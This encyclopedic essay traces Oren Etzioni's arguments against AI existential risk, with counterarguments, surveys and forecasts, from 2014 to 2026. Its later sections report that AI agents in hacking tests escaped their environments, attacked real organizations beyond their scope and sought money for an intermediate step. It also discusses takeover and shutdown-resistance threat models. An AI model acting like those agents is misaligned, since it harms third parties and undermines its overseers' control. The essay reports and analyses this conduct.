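# Oren Etzioni on existential risk and near-term AI harms, 2014–2024

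## Etzioni's first argument, that intelligence is not autonomy

Oren Etzioni is an American computer scientist who has argued publicly since 2014 that superintelligent AI is not a threat to worry about now. The danger he disputes is called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Over the next ten years he focused increasingly on near-term harms from AI that already exists or soon will, such as misuse, false information, bias and job loss.

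Etzioni made this argument after a long career in the field. He studied at Harvard, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, taught and did research at the University of Washington for twenty years, and founded several companies, according to *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star*, an interview for the Israeli business paper Calcalist (Pasovsky, 2018). Much of his research was on getting machines to extract facts from text, for which he coined the term "machine reading." The Allen School's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus* page lists him as the founder of TrueMedia.org, his later project on political deepfakes.

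In 2014 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen picked Etzioni to run a new nonprofit in Seattle, the Allen Institute for AI, or AI2. Allen first asked him whether an AI could read a reference book and then answer questions. None could, and the institute began working on this. Its stated mission was "AI for the Common Good", according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Dr. Oren Etzioni* (2017). Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from October 2016, adds that the institute also aimed to counter the message from Hollywood and some researchers that AI could menace the human race, which made responding to such warnings more or less part of Etzioni's job.

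Etzioni made this argument in response to public alarm about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if someone built an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking had also warned about it, and the press covered all of this eagerly.

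### The 1994 paper on obedient software

Etzioni had worked on AI safety long before this, though for much simpler machines. *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The paper is mostly about softbots, software robots that carry out orders on a computer. In one example, a softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

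Weld and Etzioni wanted the planner, the part of the program that picks a sequence of actions, to catch this kind of damage in advance, so they gave it two kinds of rule. A dont-disturb rule names a condition that the agent must not break, even under direct orders. A restore rule names a condition that the agent may break but should restore by the end, for example by re-compressing a file it had to open. The agent may leave that condition broken if the order itself requires it.

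The exact definition of dont-disturb is short. Let w₀ be the state of the world when the agent gets its order, and wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, after every action and for every way of filling in the variables in C, C is true in wⱼ whenever it was true in w₀. Only new violations count, then. An agent with a rule to keep certain files private need not lock a file that was already open when it arrived. For the disk example, the rule is:

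dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

In words: each item f must either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file. Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Deletion makes the second half of the rule false, so the planner looks at the first half, finds no tape copy and registers a threat. It then tries four repairs:

- It can let the action through if the damage was there from the start. It wasn't, since the file exists.
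- It can block the bad effect, if that effect depends on some condition. Deletion doesn't.
- It can make the other half of the rule true, by copying the file to tape first.
- Failing that, it must drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

If there is no safe way to carry out an order, the softbot refuses it. The checking takes little computation. For each new action, the time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the rule.

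Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the planner protects only what somebody thought to write into a rule. They also acknowledged that it needs complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that nobody else can change anything, and that its actions must have entirely predictable effects. They wrote that the most important open question was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

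### The essay of December 2014

Etzioni's reply to Bostrom, Musk and Hawking came out in December 2014. His own list of works at the University of Washington gives the title as "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us" and the outlet as Backchannel, an online magazine. The main argument fits in three lines:

1. For AI to exterminate us, as in the popular picture, a machine would need goals and a will of its own.
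2. Intelligence does not bring such goals with it.
3. So greater intelligence, by itself, is no threat.

Etzioni argued that AI can be intelligent without being autonomous. In a passage that the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* reprints, he wrote that the popular vision of doom is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He said that expecting AI to start doing what it wants is "like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations", and he attributed this confusion to our fear of becoming irrelevant.

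Etzioni also argued in the essay that AI was at a very early stage (programs of the time couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test) and that fear of it might prevent advances that save lives. Neither argument depends on his claim about autonomy.

The calculator illustrates the second premise well, since a better calculator multiplies faster but is no likelier to start multiplying unasked. It illustrates the first premise much less well, because a calculator does one sum, shows the result and stops. It never has to choose a means to an end, and the softbot with the full disk went wrong in its choice of means.

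### How the wording shifted, 2016 to 2018

Etzioni continued to make this argument. AI2's *Oren Etzioni* page lists a TEDx talk from November 2016 with almost the same title as the essay. In the October 2016 interview with Scientific American, he said that a hundred self-driving cars are not going to get together and decide to take the White House, the same point he had made with the calculator.

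In the same interview, though, he allowed that over a thousand years or an indefinite future AI could "absolutely" spell doom for the human race. He complained that such talk distracts from jobs and weapons. His concession is hard to reconcile with the calculator comparison. If intelligence never brings a will, another thousand years of progress in AI shouldn't produce one. Perhaps he meant that someone might eventually build autonomy in on purpose. If so, the essay shows only that autonomy doesn't arise by default, and much of the reassurance has to come from the claim that the danger is far off, which he tried to support with a survey of AI researchers that year.

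Etzioni (2017) makes this argument most fully in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning either can vary without the other, and drew a two-by-two table of them. He placed teenagers drinking on a Saturday night under high autonomy and low intelligence. He placed AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, under high intelligence and practically no autonomy. He called AlphaGo a "fancy calculator" that couldn't even decide to play a different game.

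This is clearer than the essay, but it also leaves room for machines that are both highly intelligent and highly autonomous, which have their own cell in the table. If the two traits are independent, intelligence neither brings autonomy nor rules it out. Bostrom had already used the same word, "orthogonal", for a related claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and he saw this as a reason to worry.

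Etzioni also used "autonomy" differently in the lecture. In the essay it meant having a will. At Stevens, his examples of dangerous autonomy were computer viruses, which spread from machine to machine and can do massive damage, and weapons that could kill without a human in the loop. Neither has a will; a virus copies itself because a person wrote it to. Autonomy in this sense means acting without supervision, and people grant it whenever it's useful. The argument has trouble with either meaning. Viruses show that software can be dangerous without a will, and if autonomy means acting unsupervised, it isn't very reassuring that machines don't develop it spontaneously, because people will give it to them.

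In 2018 Etzioni told Pasovsky that AI is simply software, and that fearing it is like worrying that automation will turn a stereo system into the Death Star. He said he was "dying for" a program that would show a little initiative. Instead he saw a "Murphy's law of AI", under which a program gets wrong everything it can get wrong. He meant this to reassure people who fear machines with minds of their own, but it is less reassuring when a program has access to anything important.

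### The reply: harm as a side effect

The main objection to this argument appeared the same month as Etzioni's essay. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he agreed with Etzioni, without naming him, that AI probably won't "wake up" or be malicious. He thought those scenarios treat machines too much like people. He worried that a very capable system might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using every available resource to reach a goal people had given it, even a dull one such as making paperclips or winning an election.

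Muehlhauser relied on two points from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The first is that the goals we give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with nearly any task. The second point matters most here because it explains how a system given an ordinary task could act as if it wanted to survive.

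If that's right, the first premise is false, and the second doesn't save the argument even if it's true. On the forum LessWrong, where SeekingEternity (2014) linked to the essay in *Etzioni*, one commenter wrote that the will we give a machine is "perfectly adequate to screw us over". Another argued that a tool is only one programming loop away from being an agent. Someone else in the thread, who mostly agreed, warned that nobody had rigorously shown that general intelligence and autonomy go together, and that Etzioni was entitled to ask for that. This seems fair. But even if the two don't naturally go together, the side-effect reply depends only on people wanting machines that carry out long tasks by themselves, and they plainly do.

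Two years later Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell put the same objection to Etzioni directly in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the risk comes from releasing, possibly irreversibly, an optimization process smarter than the people who wrote its objectives, and that it "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". Etzioni's published response listed three points of agreement but did not address this objection.

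Etzioni had plainly conceded in 1994 that a program can cause ordinary harm without having goals of its own. He and Weld closed their paper that year by asking how to stop our artifacts from harming us "in the process of obeying our orders". The softbot in their full-disk example has no goal except the one its user gave it, though they called such programs "autonomous" in the sense of unsupervised. Muehlhauser pointed LessWrong readers to the paper within days of Etzioni's essay. Etzioni never disowned the idea. At Stevens he retold the disk story with a modern voice assistant that deletes a dataset and a grant proposal, and commented that it had obeyed his command and done a huge amount of harm. He blamed a lack of common sense.

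In the 1994 paper, Weld and Etzioni don't concede the scale of the risk. Losing files is far less serious than extinction, and their softbot doesn't resist correction or gather power. Arguing from lost files to extinction requires Russell's second point, and nothing in the paper commits Etzioni to it. The closest passage is about resources. Weld and Etzioni wrote that squandering them "clearly constitutes harm" and suggested a rule that would make an agent use as little as possible, but admitted that obeying it might mean examining every possible plan. They left this small-scale version of Muehlhauser's worry unsolved.

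Muehlhauser granted that the side-effect argument alone doesn't establish a serious existential threat, since the safety problems might turn out easier than they looked. So Etzioni had a decent fallback, which was that harmful obedience is an engineering fault and engineers can fix it the way they fix others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. But the fallback differs from the argument about calculators because it depends on how well the engineering goes.

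### The agents of 2026

For a decade, both sides had to argue mostly from thought experiments. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Such agents carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports both companies' explanations. Sam Altman of OpenAI blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an outside partner.

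Anthropic then investigated further, and in September published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now also found fault with the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems they encountered were real, and they were reckless in pursuing the task.

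These findings give Etzioni some support. Although the models are far more capable than anything available in 2014, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in these cases, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The mistake that let the models out was also made by people. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, made a similar argument about the OpenAI case in July, saying that there was no "rogue" agent, only a system doing what it was built to do and a careless company. Anthropic's follow-up tests also give some support to the engineering view. In a simulated repeat, the worst model, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

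The incidents count heavily against the first premise, because software broke into real organizations' systems while trying to complete its assignment. When Anthropic reran parts of the worst incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had also looked for money because it needed some for an intermediate step. This is a modest example of Russell's prediction that a task can lead a system to seek resources, but it is far from an attempt to survive, let alone take over the planet.

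The OpenAI case also challenges Etzioni's calculator comparison. PBS reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company without instructions to do so. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) compares them to a genie granting a badly worded wish, because their goal was to satisfy a benchmark and stealing somebody else's solution was the easier way. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said similarly in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue a goal by any available means unless training has taught them otherwise. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, took the incident as the best evidence that people no longer always decide what work an AI does. Whether this refutes Etzioni depends on what counts as a machine's own goal. People supplied the final goal but not the intermediate ones, including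 the break-in, and a calculator has no intermediate goals.

The 1994 paper holds up better than the 2014 essay. Anthropic reports that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope, so in Weld and Etzioni's terms, nobody had written the dont-disturb rule. The models also started with a false description of their world, whereas Weld and Etzioni had assumed complete and correct information, the assumption they most wanted to relax. These two problems would explain an attack by their planner, but they don't fully explain what some of these models did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and attacked anyway.

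Etzioni has since debated the matter publicly with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whom he calls a "doomer", a dismissive label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether to blame the OpenAI breakout on a rogue AI or on human error. They were closer on remedies. Neither trusts companies to regulate themselves, and both would give an AI system only the access it needs.

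## How soon superintelligence might come, and whether there would be warning

Once Etzioni had allowed that AI could doom the human race in the very long run, a lot depended on dates. He had already gone looking for some. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it honours for significant contributions that usually span ten years or more. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the answers:

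| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the bottom two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 percent of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Some of their comments support him. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one fellow who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

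But "more than 25 years" has no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2600. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could. That may be right, but we can't tell from the survey results how many would have. Etzioni, not the fellows, also decided that the foreseeable future ends after 25 years. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, which is much milder than his headline.

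### The figures Bostrom used

Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys. Bostrom had run the largest himself, with the philosopher Vincent Müller, in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 replies, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked respondents to name the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence. They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad.

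One of the four groups was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. This group is the closest match to the fellows Etzioni surveyed.

| | All respondents | Most cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI 10% likely by (median) | 2022 | 2024 |
| Human-level AI 50% likely by (median) | 2040 | 2050 |
| Human-level AI 90% likely by (median) | 2075 | 2070 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | 75% | 50% |
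| Chance that the effect is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" (mean) | 18% | 8% |

To compare the two surveys, suppose that a typical member of the most-cited group had received Etzioni's question in 2016, when "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. This person puts human-level AI at 2050, so they think it is less than 50 percent likely by 2041. Superintelligence can't be likelier than that, because it can't come before human-level AI. They give even odds of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, which makes their best single guess about 2080. They would therefore answer "more than 25 years", as most of the fellows did. This comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. A typical respondent in the whole sample would give the same answer, since they put human-level AI at 2040 and see only a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years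 of it.

The surveys mostly agree, but they seem to differ on "never". A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed chose that answer for superintelligence, while only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that human-level AI would never become 50 percent likely. The questions were different, though, and someone could consistently expect human-level AI but rule out superintelligence.

Etzioni had some reason to distrust the older sample. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, including one for researchers committed to building general AI. But the most cited authors weren't recruited that way, and their median estimate was only ten years later.

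### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell was one of the 80 fellows and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about superintelligence as evidence that experts weren't worried. In their reply, Dafoe and Russell point out that Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own surveys were probably too early. They quote him denying that his argument depends on any big breakthrough being near. He argued that superintelligence could go very badly whenever it came, and that preparing for it would take a long time.

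They also noted that, despite his headline, Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited group in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect. They wrote that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that by his logic we should also ignore climate change.

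This seems right about the survey, but their historical example is weaker. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But AI researchers have often been wrong in the other direction, promising human-level machines that didn't come, and we can't tell from one anecdote which mistake to expect.

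Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that everyone now agreed the risk should be judged by data, which his article had supplied, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't explain why Russell's answer should count against Russell's view. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

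### The canaries of 2020

In February 2020 Etzioni returned to the question in MIT Technology Review with "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He later told John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that he had got tired of saying superintelligence was a long way off, hearing someone answer that it could happen in five years, and neither of them being able to prove it. So he proposed looking for events that would show AI to be closer than people thought. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

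The article appears in full, with objections between the paragraphs, in *Response to Oren Etzioni's “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…”*, a post on LessWrong. Etzioni named four canaries:

- **AI that formulates its own learning problems.** People decide what a program should learn, collect and label the data, and define success. The machine does only the "last mile" of statistics. Etzioni said that calling this machine learning is like saying that baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish and regurgitate it for them.
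- **Self-driving cars**, once they drive as well as people do.
- **AI doctors** that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans.
- **Limited versions of the Turing test**, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A program that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic would count.

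Etzioni left the full Turing test off his list of warning signs, which he called canaries, because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, too late for a warning. He also left out victories at Go because he credited those to the human team. He thought that none of the signs was close to appearing, and that until one did, worrying about superintelligence would distract from AI's effects on employment and from discrimination in sentencing and credit scoring.

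Etzioni did not try to derive the list from anything. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more careful method, in which experts jointly draw a graph of how AI milestones lead to one another and pick warning signs from it. Still, Etzioni deserves credit for saying publicly what would change his mind.

### Pascal's wager

Etzioni also attacked the idea that we should plan for a very unlikely catastrophe because it would be so bad. He compared this to Blaise Pascal's argument that we should act as if God exists, however improbable that is, because the alternative might be eternal hell. But Pascal's argument works equally well for an imaginary god who sends people to hell for acting like Christians, so the possibility of infinite harm can justify opposite actions and can't help us choose between them.

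That's a good objection to arguments that rest on infinite losses and minute probabilities, but the LessWrong reply denies that the case for preparing is one of them. People wear seatbelts and insure their houses, even though a crash on any given day or a house fire in any given year is much less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. Etzioni's own survey also counts against his objection. Six of the 80 fellows in it expected superintelligence within 25 years, and the most cited authors, on average, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent. Someone may think those numbers are far too high, but that is a disagreement about evidence and doesn't involve Pascalian reasoning.

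### Whether there would be ample time

The article depends most on Etzioni's claim, near the end, that if a canary collapses, "we will have ample time before the emergence of human-level ..." to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross.

Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that Etzioni differed little from the people he was criticising, except in expecting ample warning. Etzioni seemed to accept that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared, and that it might come soon after human-level AI, so he ought to be worried already if the warning would be short. A commenter on the forum similarly argued that if there is a real chance Etzioni is wrong about having ample time, there is a real risk to prepare for now.

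Waiting for the canary is reasonable only if the time from its collapse to human-level AI is longer than the time it takes to learn how to make such AI safe. Etzioni estimated neither. The LessWrong reply objects that he made conflicting demands on the first, since a canary is useful only if it means that human-level AI is getting close, yet he also needed it to be far enough away to leave plenty of time. This is a little unfair, because a sign can come early and still be informative. The reply is fairer about the time needed to make AI safe, because Etzioni listed off-switches and red lines as if they were routine engineering, although there was already a considerable literature on why a capable system might resist being switched off.

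A commenter under the reply added that some of the work loses its value if it comes late. Researchers are pursuing several routes to human-level AI, and learning which ones lead to something controllable helps only if it happens well before one succeeds. The reply itself, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compared Etzioni's advice to cutting a public health agency's budget because no epidemic has started yet.

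Englander argued that self-driving cars and AI doctors are products, and a company may hold back a product for safety reasons after it has the underlying ability. The warning from Etzioni's canaries would then come too late. But anyone who put AI doctors into general use would first have had to solve some safety problems, which helps Etzioni's case a little if those solutions carry over to more powerful systems.

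Both forum posts also point to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who discusses it in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Yudkowsky says there is no fire alarm for human-level AI. A fire alarm lets everybody in a building know that it's now acceptable to get up and leave. He expects no event in AI to do that, because people will keep disagreeing about what each advance means. Etzioni's list is an attempt to build such an alarm by having people agree on the signs beforehand.

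### GPT-3 and the SAT

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, came out a few months after the canaries article. It produced fluent text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it handled some tasks without special training. When Etchemendy asked about it in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni replied that it was "déjà vu all over again". In the 1950s a program had proved theorems in logic, and people thought human-level AI was close. Later they had similar hopes for expert systems. Etzioni said GPT-3 was impressive in the same way, but it couldn't understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does.

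One of his reasons was that the method was so simple. Computing the probability of the next word, he said, "doesn't mean you're understanding it". Another was that children can learn a word from one example, while GPT-3 needed vastly more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. But he allowed that language models might be another route to intelligence, just as a Boeing 747 flies differently from a bird.

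Etchemendy thought the learning-problem canary was the best of the four, but he doubted that the Turing test measured much beyond a program's ability to fool people. Etzioni agreed about the usual version. He would start with the full SAT, the American college admission exam, including the essays, and wouldn't discuss the weather or movies with a program until it had done well. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3 that was also built to predict text, had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing half and 700 on the mathematics half.

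In June 2021 Etzioni argued the sceptical side for nearly an hour on the Towards Data Science podcast, in an episode called *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI* (The TDS team, 2021). As the title suggests, he objected mainly to worrying about the risk.

### The canaries in late 2026

The conversation canary has collapsed, since ordinary chatbots can talk at length about almost any subject and easily solve the trophy and carry-on example. There were signs of this even in 2020. Etzioni took his trophy example from the Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a word like "it" refers to. A commenter under the LessWrong reply pointed out that GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, had already raised the best score on these puzzles from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people.

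Self-driving cars are a partial case. Waymo sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities, and by its own figures they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. But they operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and people still do most of the world's driving. Whether this counts as "human-level driving" depends on whether the cars have to be able to drive everywhere.

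The answer for AI doctors is also mixed. In a test conducted by text chat, Google's research system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients and diagnosed them more accurately than primary care doctors did. That covers a good part of what Etzioni asked for, though interviewing an actor by text is much easier than working a day in a hospital. No AI does a doctor's whole job unsupervised. Englander's difficulty is a practical one here, because law and liability would keep AI doctors out of general use for some time even if they were good enough.

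The learning-problem canary matters most, since both Etzioni and Etchemendy thought it the most telling. Even the LessWrong reply agreed with Etzioni that it probably wouldn't fall within ten years. Six years later, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building AI. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold. It's hard to see how machines that do only the last mile could have that effect. People still set the overall direction, so a strict reader of Etzioni's article could say that this warning sign has only partly appeared.

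### The new forecasts

Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027. In November 2026 they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human team in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence.

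They used several methods, all of which involve carrying a recent trend forward. One extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, in a straight line to the end of 2027. Another extends what researchers say about how much AI speeds up their own work, and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the group's larger model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and gives a median of February 2027.

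The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly, which gives some grounds for caution. Its members had pushed their dates back by the start of 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. By spring the dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change. The sharp revision came three months later, after a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent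 chance. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how sensitive such models can be. Changing one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model put nearly complete automation of AI research at about 2032, but that estimate dates from February, before the evidence of a speed-up. Other people have since moved towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. He also reports that many people remain sceptical.

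None of the fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right. Six expected it between then and 2041. The other 74 said later or never, and they could still turn out to be right. But if the November forecasts are even roughly correct, most of the experts Etzioni relied on were wrong by decades.

His claim about ample time faces a more immediate problem. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, the conversation canary will have given a little under five years' notice, counting from GPT-4, and the learning-problem canary would give about one. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align such a system, which in the terms above means that T is shorter than S. They could be wrong about T, as they have been before, and nobody has a good estimate of S.

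## ChatGPT, the 2023 pause letter and the rules he preferred

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it surprised Etzioni as much as it did most of his colleagues. In GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*, a podcast from the end of 2023, he called it a "wake-up call". He said researchers had known for a while what AI might do, but none had anticipated how quickly and dramatically it would arrive. He was most surprised that the new tools were general. At Stevens in 2017, he had called AI programs "savants" because each could do only one thing. Now a single program could talk about anything, and he credited it with "somewhat limited but very real intelligence".

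Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023) is a transcript of a session with Etzioni at the 2023 Aspen Forum, a policy conference. The interviewer suggested that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video) hadn't really changed his views on AI. Etzioni answered that it was remarkably powerful and "creates a new set of threats", and he disagreed with earlier speakers who had compared it to older technologies. But he still considered it a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any".

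He had also stopped comparing AI to a calculator. A calculator always does its job, he said, whereas generative AI learns from huge amounts of data, behaves unpredictably and makes things up. He now compared it to a power saw or a modern car, which may be hard to control but doesn't tell you where to go. When asked where the unpredictability comes from, he used an example from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, an ant walking along a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but the ant is only reacting in simple ways to the ground in front of it. Similarly, a chatbot's output depends entirely on its training data and on what people type.

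This is a good explanation of how something can be unpredictable without having a mind. It is less useful as reassurance, because the worry about side effects depends only on the possibility that a simple mechanism in a complicated environment can still behave in ways nobody foresaw.

Etzioni also told the audience to beware of extrapolating, "particularly along an exponential". AI had improved exponentially, but he didn't believe it would continue to, and certainly not in the very short term. His general advice is sound, since such curves do flatten eventually, but his forecast was poor, because progress has since sped up.

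### Hinton's fears and the extinction statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most of today's AI, publicly explained why he had become afraid of it. In an interview that UCLA Blueprint's *Table Talk* (2023) reprints, he said he had long thought that AI with more general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be only five.

In the middle of that month, a reporter from the German magazine Der Spiegel interviewed Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, at Amitai's apartment in Washington. It was their first joint interview, and Amitai died two weeks later, aged 94. The magazine printed it in July, and Demling (2023), in *Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, gives the whole conversation in Vietnamese. Asked whether he was afraid of AI, Oren said he feared the people who might use it, such as criminals and rogue states, rather than the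 tool itself. When the reporter brought up Hinton, Oren replied that GPT-4 was fairly intelligent but had no will of its own. He said that how much autonomy to give it was a political question that people would decide.

That answer doesn't fully address Hinton's fear, which was of future systems smarter than people, not of GPT-4. It also weakens the reassurance Oren Etzioni had offered in 2014, which now depended on people deciding well. His father, Amitai, doubted that they could decide at all. Amitai pointed out that a new drug needs approval before anyone can sell it, but if a few people in San Francisco invent a better way to make fake news tonight, everyone has to live with it.

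At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The prominent names on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom Etzioni had quoted approvingly at Stevens as saying that "it's the absence of AI technologies that's already killing people". Etzioni isn't among those names, but they are only a selection, so he may still have signed.

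The security expert Bruce Schneier said in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed the statement but didn't actually think AI could wipe out humanity. He took it to mean that the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously without panic. Etzioni could fairly cite this as a reason not to read too much into the list of signatories, though Schneier was far from dismissing the risk.

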